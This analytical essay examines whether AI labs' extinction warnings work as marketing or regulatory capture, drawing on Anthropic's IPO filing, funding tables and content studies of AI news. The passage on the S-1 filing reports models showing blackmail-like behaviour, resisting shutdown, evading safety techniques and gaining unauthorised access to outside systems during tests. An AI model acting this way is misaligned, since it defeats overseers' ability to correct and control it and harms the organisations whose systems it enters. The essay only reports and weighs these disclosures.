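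The science writer Philip Ball's view grew harsher over the autumn. In September, Ball (2026) accepted in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith, and suggested only that alarmism "might even become a kind of salesmanship". By October he was accusing Silicon Valley of ruthlessly cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the companies have told this story so well that they now seem to believe it.

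In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour uses the word "criti-hype", which the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour also grants that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. The technology critic Paris Marx is blunter about the motive, at least in the headline of Marx (2026), *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, which continues "So It Can Fill Its Pockets".

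These writers mix the claim that the labs warn of extinction in order to sell AI with the claim that the warnings do sell it. The first claim needs evidence that the speakers don't believe what they say, such as a memo or a former employee's account. Ball and Seymour offer no such evidence and don't need to, because they concede that the speakers are sincere. The second needs evidence that customers or investors paid more because of the warnings. Serazio hasn't measured this, and his own research doesn't fit the idea well. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials apparently promise help with tasks like running a book club and don't mention extinction. He could reply that the warnings are meant for investors, who don't base their decisions on commercials.

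The phrase "intentional or not" also makes the argument hard to test, because critics can accuse a lab that warns of hyping its product and a lab that keeps quiet of hiding the danger. Barnett and his co-founders complained that the case for doom is hard to test too.

The warnings have caused visible problems for Anthropic. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* treated Coxon's resignation as trouble for the share sale. Sacks, who also claimed that someone had orchestrated the resignation, said the sale "must be paused" for an investigation. After the company filed its papers, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that the risks needed more scrutiny before they reached the public markets, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). These problems don't rule out a net benefit to the company,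 but any assessment of the warnings as marketing has to include them.

Critics also point to what the labs do while they warn. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out that in June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a paper calling for a global slowdown, released a new flagship model and filed for a share sale, all within a fortnight. The timing doesn't show whether the labs are sincere, even though it looks like hypocrisy. Entirely sincere people would behave the same way if they held a belief Seymour describes, that worse people will build the technology if conscientious people don't.

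### Staff who say they mean it

Coxon expected to be accused of marketing and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." He added that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and are more frightened in private. If he is right, they understate their fears in public, whereas the marketing argument predicts that they would exaggerate them. Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Fortune (2026) reported that two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

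Some sceptics also think there are sincere believers at the AI companies. Marcus, who thinks the extinction scenario is absurd, sees good reason to believe that at least some of the companies really believe in it. Cal Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, writes that the more he talks to people connected to the labs, the more he believes that commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their irresponsible behaviour. He also thinks money plays a part, and suspects that OpenAI's interest in a share sale added to the pressure to do well on a benchmark.

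The marketing argument hardly fits some of the people who give these warnings. Hinton gave up his job at Google. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He believed that refusing would cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned, but OpenAI dropped the threat to take them after it became public. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop AI companies from building superintelligence, which would be unlikely to benefit their shareholders.

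Giving up money is good evidence of sincerity, though people also act for status, friendship and a sense of mission. A nonprofit that warns of extinction depends on donors who fear it, and a bestselling book about it earns royalties. More importantly, sincere people can be wrong. Labs attract staff who already expect AI to be immensely powerful, so agreement among them partly reflects who applied. Ball goes further and thinks working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. That is too strong for questions about what the models do in tests, where outsiders see less, but fairer for subjects such as war, which Marcus says the people giving the warnings don't understand.

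### Comparisons with religion and science fiction

Even if the people warning of extinction are sincere, critics can still call their belief a religious faith. Marcus recalls that *The New York Times Book Review* compared Yudkowsky and Soares's book to Scientology. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* highlights a gentler remark: "I don't think it's a cult, but it's a religion." The warnings resemble a religion in that they describe an approaching end, a small group that saw it coming, and a paradise for humanity if things go well. Amodei himself advises against thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way" in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

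Warnings of nuclear war and of climate change also describe an approaching catastrophe that a minority saw early, so the shape of the story is little evidence of whether it is true. The comparison would count against the claim only if believers held on to it whatever happened, and the record on this is mixed. Yudkowsky and Soares leave little room for evidence from today's models to change their minds. Hinton did change his mind about the timing. Until shortly before he left Google, he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more.

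The religion comparison is useful in raising doubt about how many people reached their fear of AI independently. The Freethink article traces the warnings largely to two overlapping movements. Rationalists, who gathered around Yudkowsky's writing and the forum LessWrong, try to improve their own reasoning. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in November 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. He was boasting and is hardly neutral, but if he is right, some of the worried executives read the same essays, so their warnings should not all be counted as separate discoveries of the danger.

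One argument is that people fear AI because they grew up with science fiction like *The Terminator*. Benj Edwards, a reporter at Ars Technica, told Freethink that films have "primed and conditioned" everyone to expect a machine takeover. That could help explain why the warnings spread so fast, but it explains less about the people who write them, who seldom imagine a machine that hates humans. Critics of the warnings also find the imagery useful. Jacobin illustrated Seymour's attack on the "extinction fantasy" with a still of Arnold Schwarzenegger in *Terminator 2*.

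### The stock-market filing

On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, the investor and writer Azeem Azhar proposed a way to tell whether Anthropic believed its own staff. If the company was intellectually honest, he wrote, "this risk better appear on their S-1". He called this the best test of whether it was serious, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). A company files an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. The filing must set out the risks to investors, who can sue if the company misleads them.

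The idea had an obvious appeal, because companies face more serious consequences for what they tell investors than for what they say elsewhere. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how lawyers would word the risk. The website The State of AI predicted that "extinction" would be replaced by more manageable language about catastrophic and societal-scale risk.

Anthropic made its S-1 filing public on 26 October, after Reuters saw a draft in September. Its main sentence on the subject says that concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI, if people build and run it without appropriate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if someone misuses it or lets it act with great autonomy. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the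 sentence in full. The sentence gives no probability and refers to existential risk, which is a broader term than "extinction", though the word "extinction" appeared in headlines, including that of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

Anthropic is more concrete elsewhere. It tells investors that:

- its models have shown behaviour resembling blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down;
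- models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline;
- four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests, although it found no sign that they pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks;
- the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

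Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that few if any public companies have ever suggested to investors that their technology could cause human extinction. Reporters also remarked on the length of the filing's risk section, which fills more than 90 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors, against 15,600 in the filing of Meta, the owner of Facebook. But length is weak evidence that a company's technology endangers humanity, since the quantum computing company Quantinuum, which is not accused of posing such a danger, used 50,400 words. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, as saying that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

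Anthropic therefore passed Azhar's test as he worded it, but it would probably have passed whether or not its leaders believed the warning. Hubinger had publicly estimated the risk at more than 10%, under his own name, while working for the company. A filing that left the subject out would have invited lawsuits, and The State of AI had already pointed out that underplaying the risk might be the more dangerous choice. Believers and cautious lawyers would both include the sentence, so its presence is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, and much weaker than its absence would have been.

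The wording of Anthropic's S-1 is slightly better evidence, and it counts against the marketing argument. A company that wanted to sell shares by sounding dangerous could have stressed the danger throughout the 300-page filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the filing mentions existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment as an ordinary engineering matter, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Mowshowitz takes extinction seriously, so he would have liked a stronger warning, but he reads the document closely.

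He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. That should interest the other side more than the famous sentence. On the day of the share sale, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that Anthropic warns the public about this process while boasting of it to investors as a competitive advantage. Mills notes a passage where the company admits part of the conflict, conceding that its models' abilities may advance faster than the matching safety measures. So the filing supports a modest version of Serazio's view, because the power Anthropic is selling comes from the same process that frightens its staff. But it doesn't show that investors were paying for the fear itself.

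### Whether the warnings made the labs rich

Marcus makes the bolder claim that a decade of "Doomer" talk has made the frontier labs wealthier and more powerful. He says that whenever the warners scream that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". He gives no figures, and the claim is true only if the labs are richer than they would have been without the warnings.

He has a good case for the labs' early years. Seymour notes that OpenAI was founded in 2015 partly out of fear of dangerous AI, as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had bought. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Some of the labs' early money also came from people who feared the technology. Open Philanthropy, the main charitable funder of AI safety, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder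 of Skype who has long warned of extinction, led Anthropic's first investment round of $124 million in 2021. At least two of today's leading labs might not exist in their present form without the warnings, although other companies could have taken their place.

Anthropic's later revenue and investment have simpler explanations than warnings about AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. According to Mowshowitz, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in late May, more than three months before Coxon's post. The September panic therefore didn't create the demand, though this doesn't rule out that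 older warnings helped.

The success of a company that doesn't warn of extinction also counts against Marcus. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has complained that talk of doom does harm, and in October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. Investors were evidently willing to put money into AI without such warnings. But Nvidia sells chips to the labs, so it would also gain from any money the warnings brought them.

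Anthropic's share sale does not show how the warning affected investors. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that the company raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the shares closed the day 17% above the offer price, even though US share indexes were at seven-month lows. That gain was ordinary, since Ritter's long-running figures put the average first-day gain for American IPOs since 1980 at a little under 20%, so it is not evidence that investors rewarded Anthropic for sounding dangerous. They may have bought the shares despite the warning, because of it, or without thinking about it.

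### Rules that shut out rivals

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to protect the public come to serve the industry they govern. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, a frightened government will pass rules that large companies can afford to follow and start-ups can't. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, read Coxon's interviews in September 2026 as a pitch for regulation, and said in its headline that only a few people win from "AI hysteria".

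Andreessen made the most careful version of this charge in 2023, borrowing from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it removed their competition. The bootleggers profited even though the Baptists were sincere. Andreessen's argument therefore depends on who gains from the law Hubinger helps to bring about, whether or not Hubinger is honest.

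The claim that AI companies want regulation to keep out competitors can be checked against the rules they have supported. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency for powerful models, which would have suited a company that was already large. But OpenAI was also lobbying to soften the European Union's AI Act that year, and by May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". A company that wanted licences to keep out competitors would not have turned against them once it was further ahead. Anthropic did endorse a Californian safety law in 2025, but the law's heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million. It mostly burdens Anthropic and its largest rivals, so it is a poor way to keep out start-ups.

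Regulatory capture is a more plausible motive for a general slowdown, because a slowdown helps whichever company is ahead. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. A leader protecting its position would ask for that, but so would a company that feared the technology and thought that stopping alone would only hand the lead to somebody careless. On the day of the share sale, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe. If Anthropic ever waits while a rival overtakes it, that will be much better evidence of its motives than either side has now.

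### Who pays whom

All sides in this debate have rich backers. The table lists some of the larger or better documented sums, including some from foundations that support work on present harms.

| Date | Who gave | Who received it, and for what | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute, for research on AI safety | $10 million |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | Future of Life Institute, in cryptocurrency | over $500 million |
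| December 2021 | Ford, MacArthur and other foundations | Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, at its launch | $3.7 million |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Horizon Institute, for fellows in Washington | nearly $3 million |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | American Journalism Project, for local news | $5 million |
| 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others | Leading the Future, to elect candidates who favour light regulation | $125 million |
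| By February 2026 | Meta | Its own political committees, for state elections | $65 million |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Public First Action, to support candidates who favour AI safeguards | $20 million |

The Freethink article names Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried as the biggest funders of the movements behind the warnings. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. The article holds the three men responsible for "hundreds of organizations" but lists few of these organizations. Marcus guesses that the "Doomers" have raised close to a billion dollars or more. This is plausible, because Buterin's gift alone accounts for over half of that amount, though the recipients may not have spent all the money.

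All three of these donors also invested in Anthropic. FTX and its affiliates put in about $500 million in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company. These are conflicts of interest, and a reporter who quotes a group these donors fund should mention them. These conflicts don't show that the donors wanted to raise the value of their shares, and some of the groups they funded, including Yudkowsky's institute, want to stop companies like Anthropic.

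The political money is more lopsided. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend without limit on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its $125 million is about six times what Anthropic gave Public First Action, which also had other donors. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law, and a sister group announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal rulebook. People who suspect regulatory capture can point to Anthropic's gift as an AI company spending money to elect candidates who support regulation, but most of the industry's disclosed election money in the table went to the other side.

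None of these sums shows that a donor changed what anyone wrote or how anyone voted. Politico reported in 2023 that Horizon fellows, funded by Open Philanthropy, were working in congressional offices and federal agencies that dealt with AI. Open Philanthropy stressed that Horizon was separate. Working in a senator's office certainly gives a fellow access, but to show influence, someone would have to trace a clause in a bill to a fellow and give reasons to think the office would not have written it anyway. By the same standard, a victory for a candidate whom Leading the Future supported doesn't show that the advertisements won the seat.

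Journalism receives money from both sides. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose donors have included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, pays for early-career reporters to work in newsrooms such as *Time* and NBC News. AI companies pay publishers far more. News Corp's 2024 licensing deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and in 2025 OpenAI began funding new local newsrooms at Axios. Critics of the warnings tend to bring up Tarbell's kind of funding, while critics of the AI companies tend to bring up the companies' payments to publishers.

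Influence on the articles is harder to find. Axios has covered the extinction debate heavily, and often in alarming terms, since OpenAI became its partner. That could show independence, or it could serve OpenAI's interests if, as some critics argue, extinction warnings are a form of marketing. Asterisk, a magazine with funding from Open Philanthropy, published one of the more thorough attacks on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Two examples can't rule out pressure elsewhere. A fellowship is more likely to affect the choice of subject, since a newsroom with a free AI reporter will run more stories about AI, whatever conclusions the reporter reaches.

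Extinction warnings also attract readers, which gives editors their own reason to print them. Ian Hogarth's 2023 essay on "God-like AI" was the most read story on the *Financial Times* website on the day it appeared. Steve Rose of *The Guardian* said that year that his article on the worst cases for AI had drawn five times as many readers as the one on the best cases. Freethink cited both examples in its case against the "AI panic", and they suggest that publishers would have run such warnings even without Moskovitz's money.

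## What content analyses of the news show

According to Freethink, dystopian pictures of AI have "far outweighed the utopian ones". Its article quotes Nick Diakopoulos, who studies communication at Northwestern University, on "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that many computer scientists complain in private about coverage obsessed with "killer robots".

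Content analysis can test such complaints. Researchers collect articles by a fixed rule and have people or software sort them all into the same set of categories, so that others can repeat the count. Diakopoulos has since helped run two large counts of AI news, and neither suggests that extinction dominates it.

### How much of the coverage concerns extinction

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, leading American newspapers rarely mentioned the risk of human extinction from AI. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles published between July 2021 and June 2022: 60 from *The New York Times*, 48 from *The Washington Post* and 100 from *The Wall Street Journal*. Each article mentioned AI in its title or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded the articles by hand on 40 points, and they mostly agreed when tested on some of the same articles.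 Only "a few articles" mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and just five mentioned massive job losses. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared.

The widest count is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers January 2022 to October 2024, the years when the warnings became famous. It includes 42,853 English-language articles that contained at least one of 41 terms, such as "chatbot" or "facial recognition". The articles came from 168 national news outlets in 27 countries, though American outlets published 43% of the articles.

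OpenAI's GPT-4o model then did most of the reading. It picked out the articles that described an effect of AI on people or society, summarized each negative effect in one sentence, and put each summary into one category. It found 47,731 negative effects in 16,312 articles. An article that describes several kinds of harm can appear in several rows of the table.

| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
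|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories, but the researchers started with twelve and kept only the six that GPT-4o recognised well. In the full list, which counts negative effects rather than articles, existential risk ranked ninth of twelve, with 3.5% of the effects.

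The 7.2% figure is also a share of only the articles that mention a harm. Existential risk accounts for about 2.8% of all 42,853 articles. That share depends on the search terms, which include "self-driving car", "virtual reality" and "weapons system". A search for "artificial intelligence" alone would return fewer articles about gadgets and probably give a higher share.

To check GPT-4o's sorting, two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand and agreed almost perfectly with each other. They put 38 in the existential category. GPT-4o found 95% of those, but about a quarter of the summaries it labeled existential belonged in other categories. The true share is therefore probably a little below 7.2%, although 38 examples are too few to correct the figure precisely.

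The share was not large in any region. It was 9.0% in Europe and the Middle East and 6.7% in North America, and it was lowest in Africa.

*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a more recent commercial study, covers 6,006 articles from 500 leading outlets in 45 markets. CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for corporate clients, analysed them from January to June 2026. It tracked 16 narratives, including "AI as an existential threat". The four most common were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner, and an AI arms race. The leading worry in 2025 was the loss of human oversight, but in 2026 coverage shifted to more immediate threats such as cybercrime and misinformation. CARMA writes for public relations staff, so its categories reflect what matters to a company's reputation, but its result is consistent with the academic counts.

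### How one article would be coded

These shares depend heavily on how each research team defines "existential". Two more studies illustrate this because they sorted similar material into different categories.

The first, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), is by the team behind the 27-country count. They used the same months, the same model and similar search terms, but covered only six countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They found 12,385 articles from 105 outlets that described harm from AI. They used the seven broad categories of the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Existential risk is not one of the seven, so extinction falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", along with ordinary malfunctions.

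People did the main coding in the other study, *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025). It covered one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of four countries: *The Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post*, *The Guardian* and *The Sun*, Germany's *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and *Bild*, and Switzerland's *Tages-Anzeiger* and *Blick*. The articles date from November 2020 to November 2022, ending about two weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Eleven trained coders found an interpretation of AI in 1,588 of 2,594 articles. They assigned each interpretation to one of six frames and noted who voiced it. Extinction belongs to the "boon and bane" frame, which also covers claims that AI will cure everything.

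Now take an invented newspaper report on an AI conference. A computer scientist says that AI could wipe out humanity. The reporter recalls a driverless car that drove into a parked van. A union official expects AI to destroy thousands of office jobs, and a retired general fears that terrorists will use it to design a biological weapon. By the published definitions, the three studies would probably code the report like this:

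| Statement | 27 countries | Six countries | Eight newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could wipe out humanity | Existential | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Boon and bane (negative) |
| A driverless car hit a van | System and operational | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Scientific and technical uncertainty |
| Office jobs will disappear | Societal | Socioeconomic and environmental | Economic consequences (negative) |
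| Terrorists could design a weapon | Content safety | Malicious actors and misuse | Progress (negative) |

In the 27-country study, the report counts as an article about existential risk even if the scientist gets only one sentence out of forty. If an editor cuts that sentence, it no longer counts. The same cut doesn't change the report's category in the six-country study, because that category depends on the car.

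In the six-country study, 20.1% of the American articles fell into a category that includes extinction. In the 27-country study, 6.7% of the North American articles, nine-tenths of which were American, concerned existential risk. Quoting the first figure as the share of articles about extinction would overstate that share about threefold.

The coding could also change if the scientist warned only that people could lose control of AI. Allaham and colleagues define existential risk as the potential extinction of humanity or the collapse of civilisation, so a strict coder would not count her warning. But their own examples include a loss of control that leads to war and the use of nuclear weapons, so a generous coder might count it. The general's biological weapon falls under content safety, along with sexual deepfakes, even though a pandemic could kill billions. A reader who uses "doom" for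 extinction, loss of control and misuse would count more articles than the researchers did.

The printed instructions to GPT-4o give a definition of "existential threats" that concerns unequal access to AI, apparently copied from the category above it. The model's choices still matched the human ones well, so either it relied on the category's name or the mistake is only in the printed version.

### Tone and frames

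News coverage of AI could be negative overall even if it rarely mentioned extinction. Vicsek and colleagues found a fairly even balance in the year before ChatGPT, with 46% of articles mainly stressing AI's benefits and 37% its drawbacks, though this varied a good deal between newspapers.

| Newspaper | Mainly costs | Mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|
| *The Washington Post* | 50% | 29% |
| *The New York Times* | 43% | 38% |
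| *The Wall Street Journal* | 27% | 58% |

They call the tone cautious because most articles dealt with present uses and few made grand promises. When journalists discussed expectations, they more often wrote that AI had failed to meet them. More than half of the articles mentioned that AI did not work well enough, by far the most common drawback. One *New York Times* article treated IBM's Watson system as a lesson in hubris. This complaint is almost the opposite of an extinction warning, which assumes that AI will work extremely well.

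Zai and colleagues found more positive coverage in their eight newspapers over roughly the same period. Progress was the most common frame, making up 35.5% of all the interpretations their coders found, and most of these were favourable. Ethics and morality was the least common of the six frames. Nielsen cites Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, whose review of 30 earlier studies also found that coverage was largely positive and focused on economics.

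Sanchis reports that positive coverage of AI fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in the first half of 2026, while negative coverage grew. Of the objections to AI in those articles, 32% were general ethical concerns, 13% were about job losses, 9% about monopoly power, and 8% each about military use and privacy. Extinction does not appear as a separate objection.

Close reading can pick up imagery that a count of topics misses. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the first open letters. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, writers in all three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change. The comparisons were therefore not limited to the American press, but the finding does not show how common they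 were. Magalhães and Smit found that the main theme was inevitability, the idea that AI will change everything but nobody knows how. Magalhães thinks this theme served large technology companies because it left little room for people who want to resist the technology.

### Left-wing and right-wing outlets

Both counts that used GPT-4o also compared outlets by political leaning, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Across the 27 countries, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of right-wing outlets' articles about harm and 6.8% of left-wing outlets'. The share was 23.1% for right-wing outlets in Australia and New Zealand, but Allaham and colleagues had very few articles from them (3 out of 13 would give that percentage).

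The six-country study suggests that left-wing and right-wing American outlets also meant different things by unsafe AI. Left-wing outlets wrote about systems that perform badly, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break, while right-wing outlets concentrated on systems that might "annihilate" humankind or escape control. Allaham and colleagues give examples of this contrast but do not count how many articles fit it, so the examples are weaker evidence than the percentages.

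Discrimination and toxicity showed a similar split, appearing in 36.1% of the articles in right-wing outlets and 24.9% of those in left-wing ones. The two sides were often making opposite complaints, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the American right worries more about biased AI. Right-wing writers objected to a Google system that drew America's founders as people of colour, while left-wing writers objected to mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour.

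These comparisons rest on a small number of websites. Three of them, Hot Air, NewsBusters and The Daily Caller, supplied about three-quarters of the American right-wing articles, and Mashable, which mostly covers technology and entertainment, supplied more than a third of the left-wing ones. NewsBusters exists to accuse the media of liberal bias, which may partly explain the right-wing sites' interest in biased chatbots. The figures are a poor guide to conservative or liberal journalism in general, but they are evidence against the idea that extinction is mainly a left-wing worry.

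### Four narratives and three debates

Sorting statements by topic doesn't show what the writer wants done about them. In October 2024 the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi and four colleagues proposed a list of narratives in *Nature Human Behaviour* that comes closer to this. A narrative in their sense combines a view of AI's dangers with a view of what should happen next. The University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) describes the first three roughly as follows:

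- existential risk: future AI could escape human control, perhaps with catastrophic results;
- effective accelerationism: AI should develop fast, because it can solve global problems and the risks are minimal;
- real, immediate societal risks: the threats that matter are current ones, such as deepfakes and damage to the environment.

The fourth, balanced risks, gives weight to both present and future dangers. Gilardi and his colleagues argue that each narrative may serve commercial, political or other interests, and that a dominant one could distort policy and research. According to the Hertie School, where one of them works, they asked for independent studies to test this. Their list gives researchers four narratives to look for, but it doesn't show that any of them dominates the news.

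Coders who use the list must also assume that each text has one main story. The invented conference report contains both an extinction warning and a complaint about jobs, so a coder could call it balanced even though nobody quoted in it holds a balanced view.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, started without a fixed list. They fed newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 into software that groups texts with similar language. They also interviewed 57 people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and asked what these topics meant to them and how they were related. From all this they identified three debates:

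- method: whether experts design an AI system's abilities from the top down, or the abilities emerge as companies train larger systems with more computing power;
- mind: whether AI is a passive tool or something closer to a humanlike mind;
- morality: how people should use AI, and above all whether to slow its development down or speed it up.

People who fear extinction from AI usually expect its abilities to emerge unplanned, think of it as having goals of its own, and want to slow its development. But someone can hold some of these views without the others. An accelerationist may share the first two and want to speed up development, while a trade unionist may see AI as merely a tool that employers abuse and still want to slow it down. Allaham and colleagues would classify the unionist's complaint as a societal risk and the extinction warning as an existential risk, though both speakers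 might support the same law.

The interviews also suggest why people use simple frames. AI professionals used them to keep up with the news, explain their work to friends and family, decide who is responsible for harm, and weigh one goal against another. These professionals know far more about AI than most newspaper readers, so the public may not use the same three frames.

### Who gets quoted

Most studies find that business features prominently in AI news. Nielsen reports that nearly 60% of articles in British coverage from 2018 were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Vicsek and colleagues found company sources in 155 of the 208 American articles from 2021 and 2022, researchers and other experts outside companies in 134, politicians and officials in 35, and activists in only 8.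 Sanchis reports that chief executives made up almost half of all the commentators in early 2026.

The tone of articles varied greatly with their sources. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product described, 71% mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with such a stake. Vicsek and colleagues count university researchers who describe their own systems among those with a stake, which is sensible because they may be seeking funding. But the sources did not necessarily cause the tone. Reporters covering a new product tend to quote its makers and describe what it is good for, whatever their own views.

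In the eight-newspaper study, Zai and colleagues counted the speakers twice, once by hand and once with software, and their results show how much the answer can depend on the method.

| Type of speaker | Coded by hand | Coded by software |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |

The software looked for names that were the grammatical subject of a sentence, so it could count the president as a speaker in "The president signed an order on AI", even though he says nothing in it. It also missed most journalists, who rarely name themselves in their own articles. The human coders looked for whoever was interpreting AI, and that was usually the reporter. The paper reports no statistically significant difference between the two sets of results, but this looks like a mistake, because the test value it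 gives would be strong evidence of a difference.

The hand count is much more believable on who speaks. Software is better when the categories are simple and there are tens of thousands of articles, as long as people check a sample. But hand coders have to judge what counts as an interpretation, and these eleven agreed well but not perfectly.

By the hand count, journalists supplied most of the interpretation themselves. Among the other speakers, business accounted for about 36% and scientists for 31%. Business people and politicians were the most euphoric about AI, while campaigners, citizens and non-scientific experts were more likely to sound apocalyptic. There is little sign in these eight newspapers that companies were using the press to market their products through fear before ChatGPT. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement on extinction only in May 2023,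 so the pattern may have changed since.

### Whether the media are flooded with doom

Taken literally, the complaint is wrong for the years researchers have counted. The 27-country study found about 1,180 articles that mentioned existential risk in 157 outlets over 34 months, which is seven or eight per outlet. The researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. If the missing articles mentioned existential risk at the same rate, the average outlet still published fewer than one such article a month.

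The same data give little support to a weaker version of the complaint, that AI news is relentlessly negative. Only 38% of the articles mentioned any harm, and many of those will have mentioned benefits too.

The claim has more support for headlines and for short periods. Freethink relies on a study of British headlines from early 2023, which found that they were often sensational and tended to focus on warnings. Nielsen cites what seems to be the same research as evidence that headlines swung between great promise and imminent danger. A headline can be more alarming than the article beneath it, and many people read only the headline.

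An average over a long period can also conceal a short surge in coverage. If, hypothetically, half of the 1,180 articles had appeared in two months while the total amount of AI news stayed steady, existential risk would have featured in nearly a quarter of all AI articles in those months, and the average for the whole period would still be 2.8%. A smaller surge may have followed the open letters of 2023, but Allaham and colleagues give only one figure for the whole period, so their results can't show whether it did.

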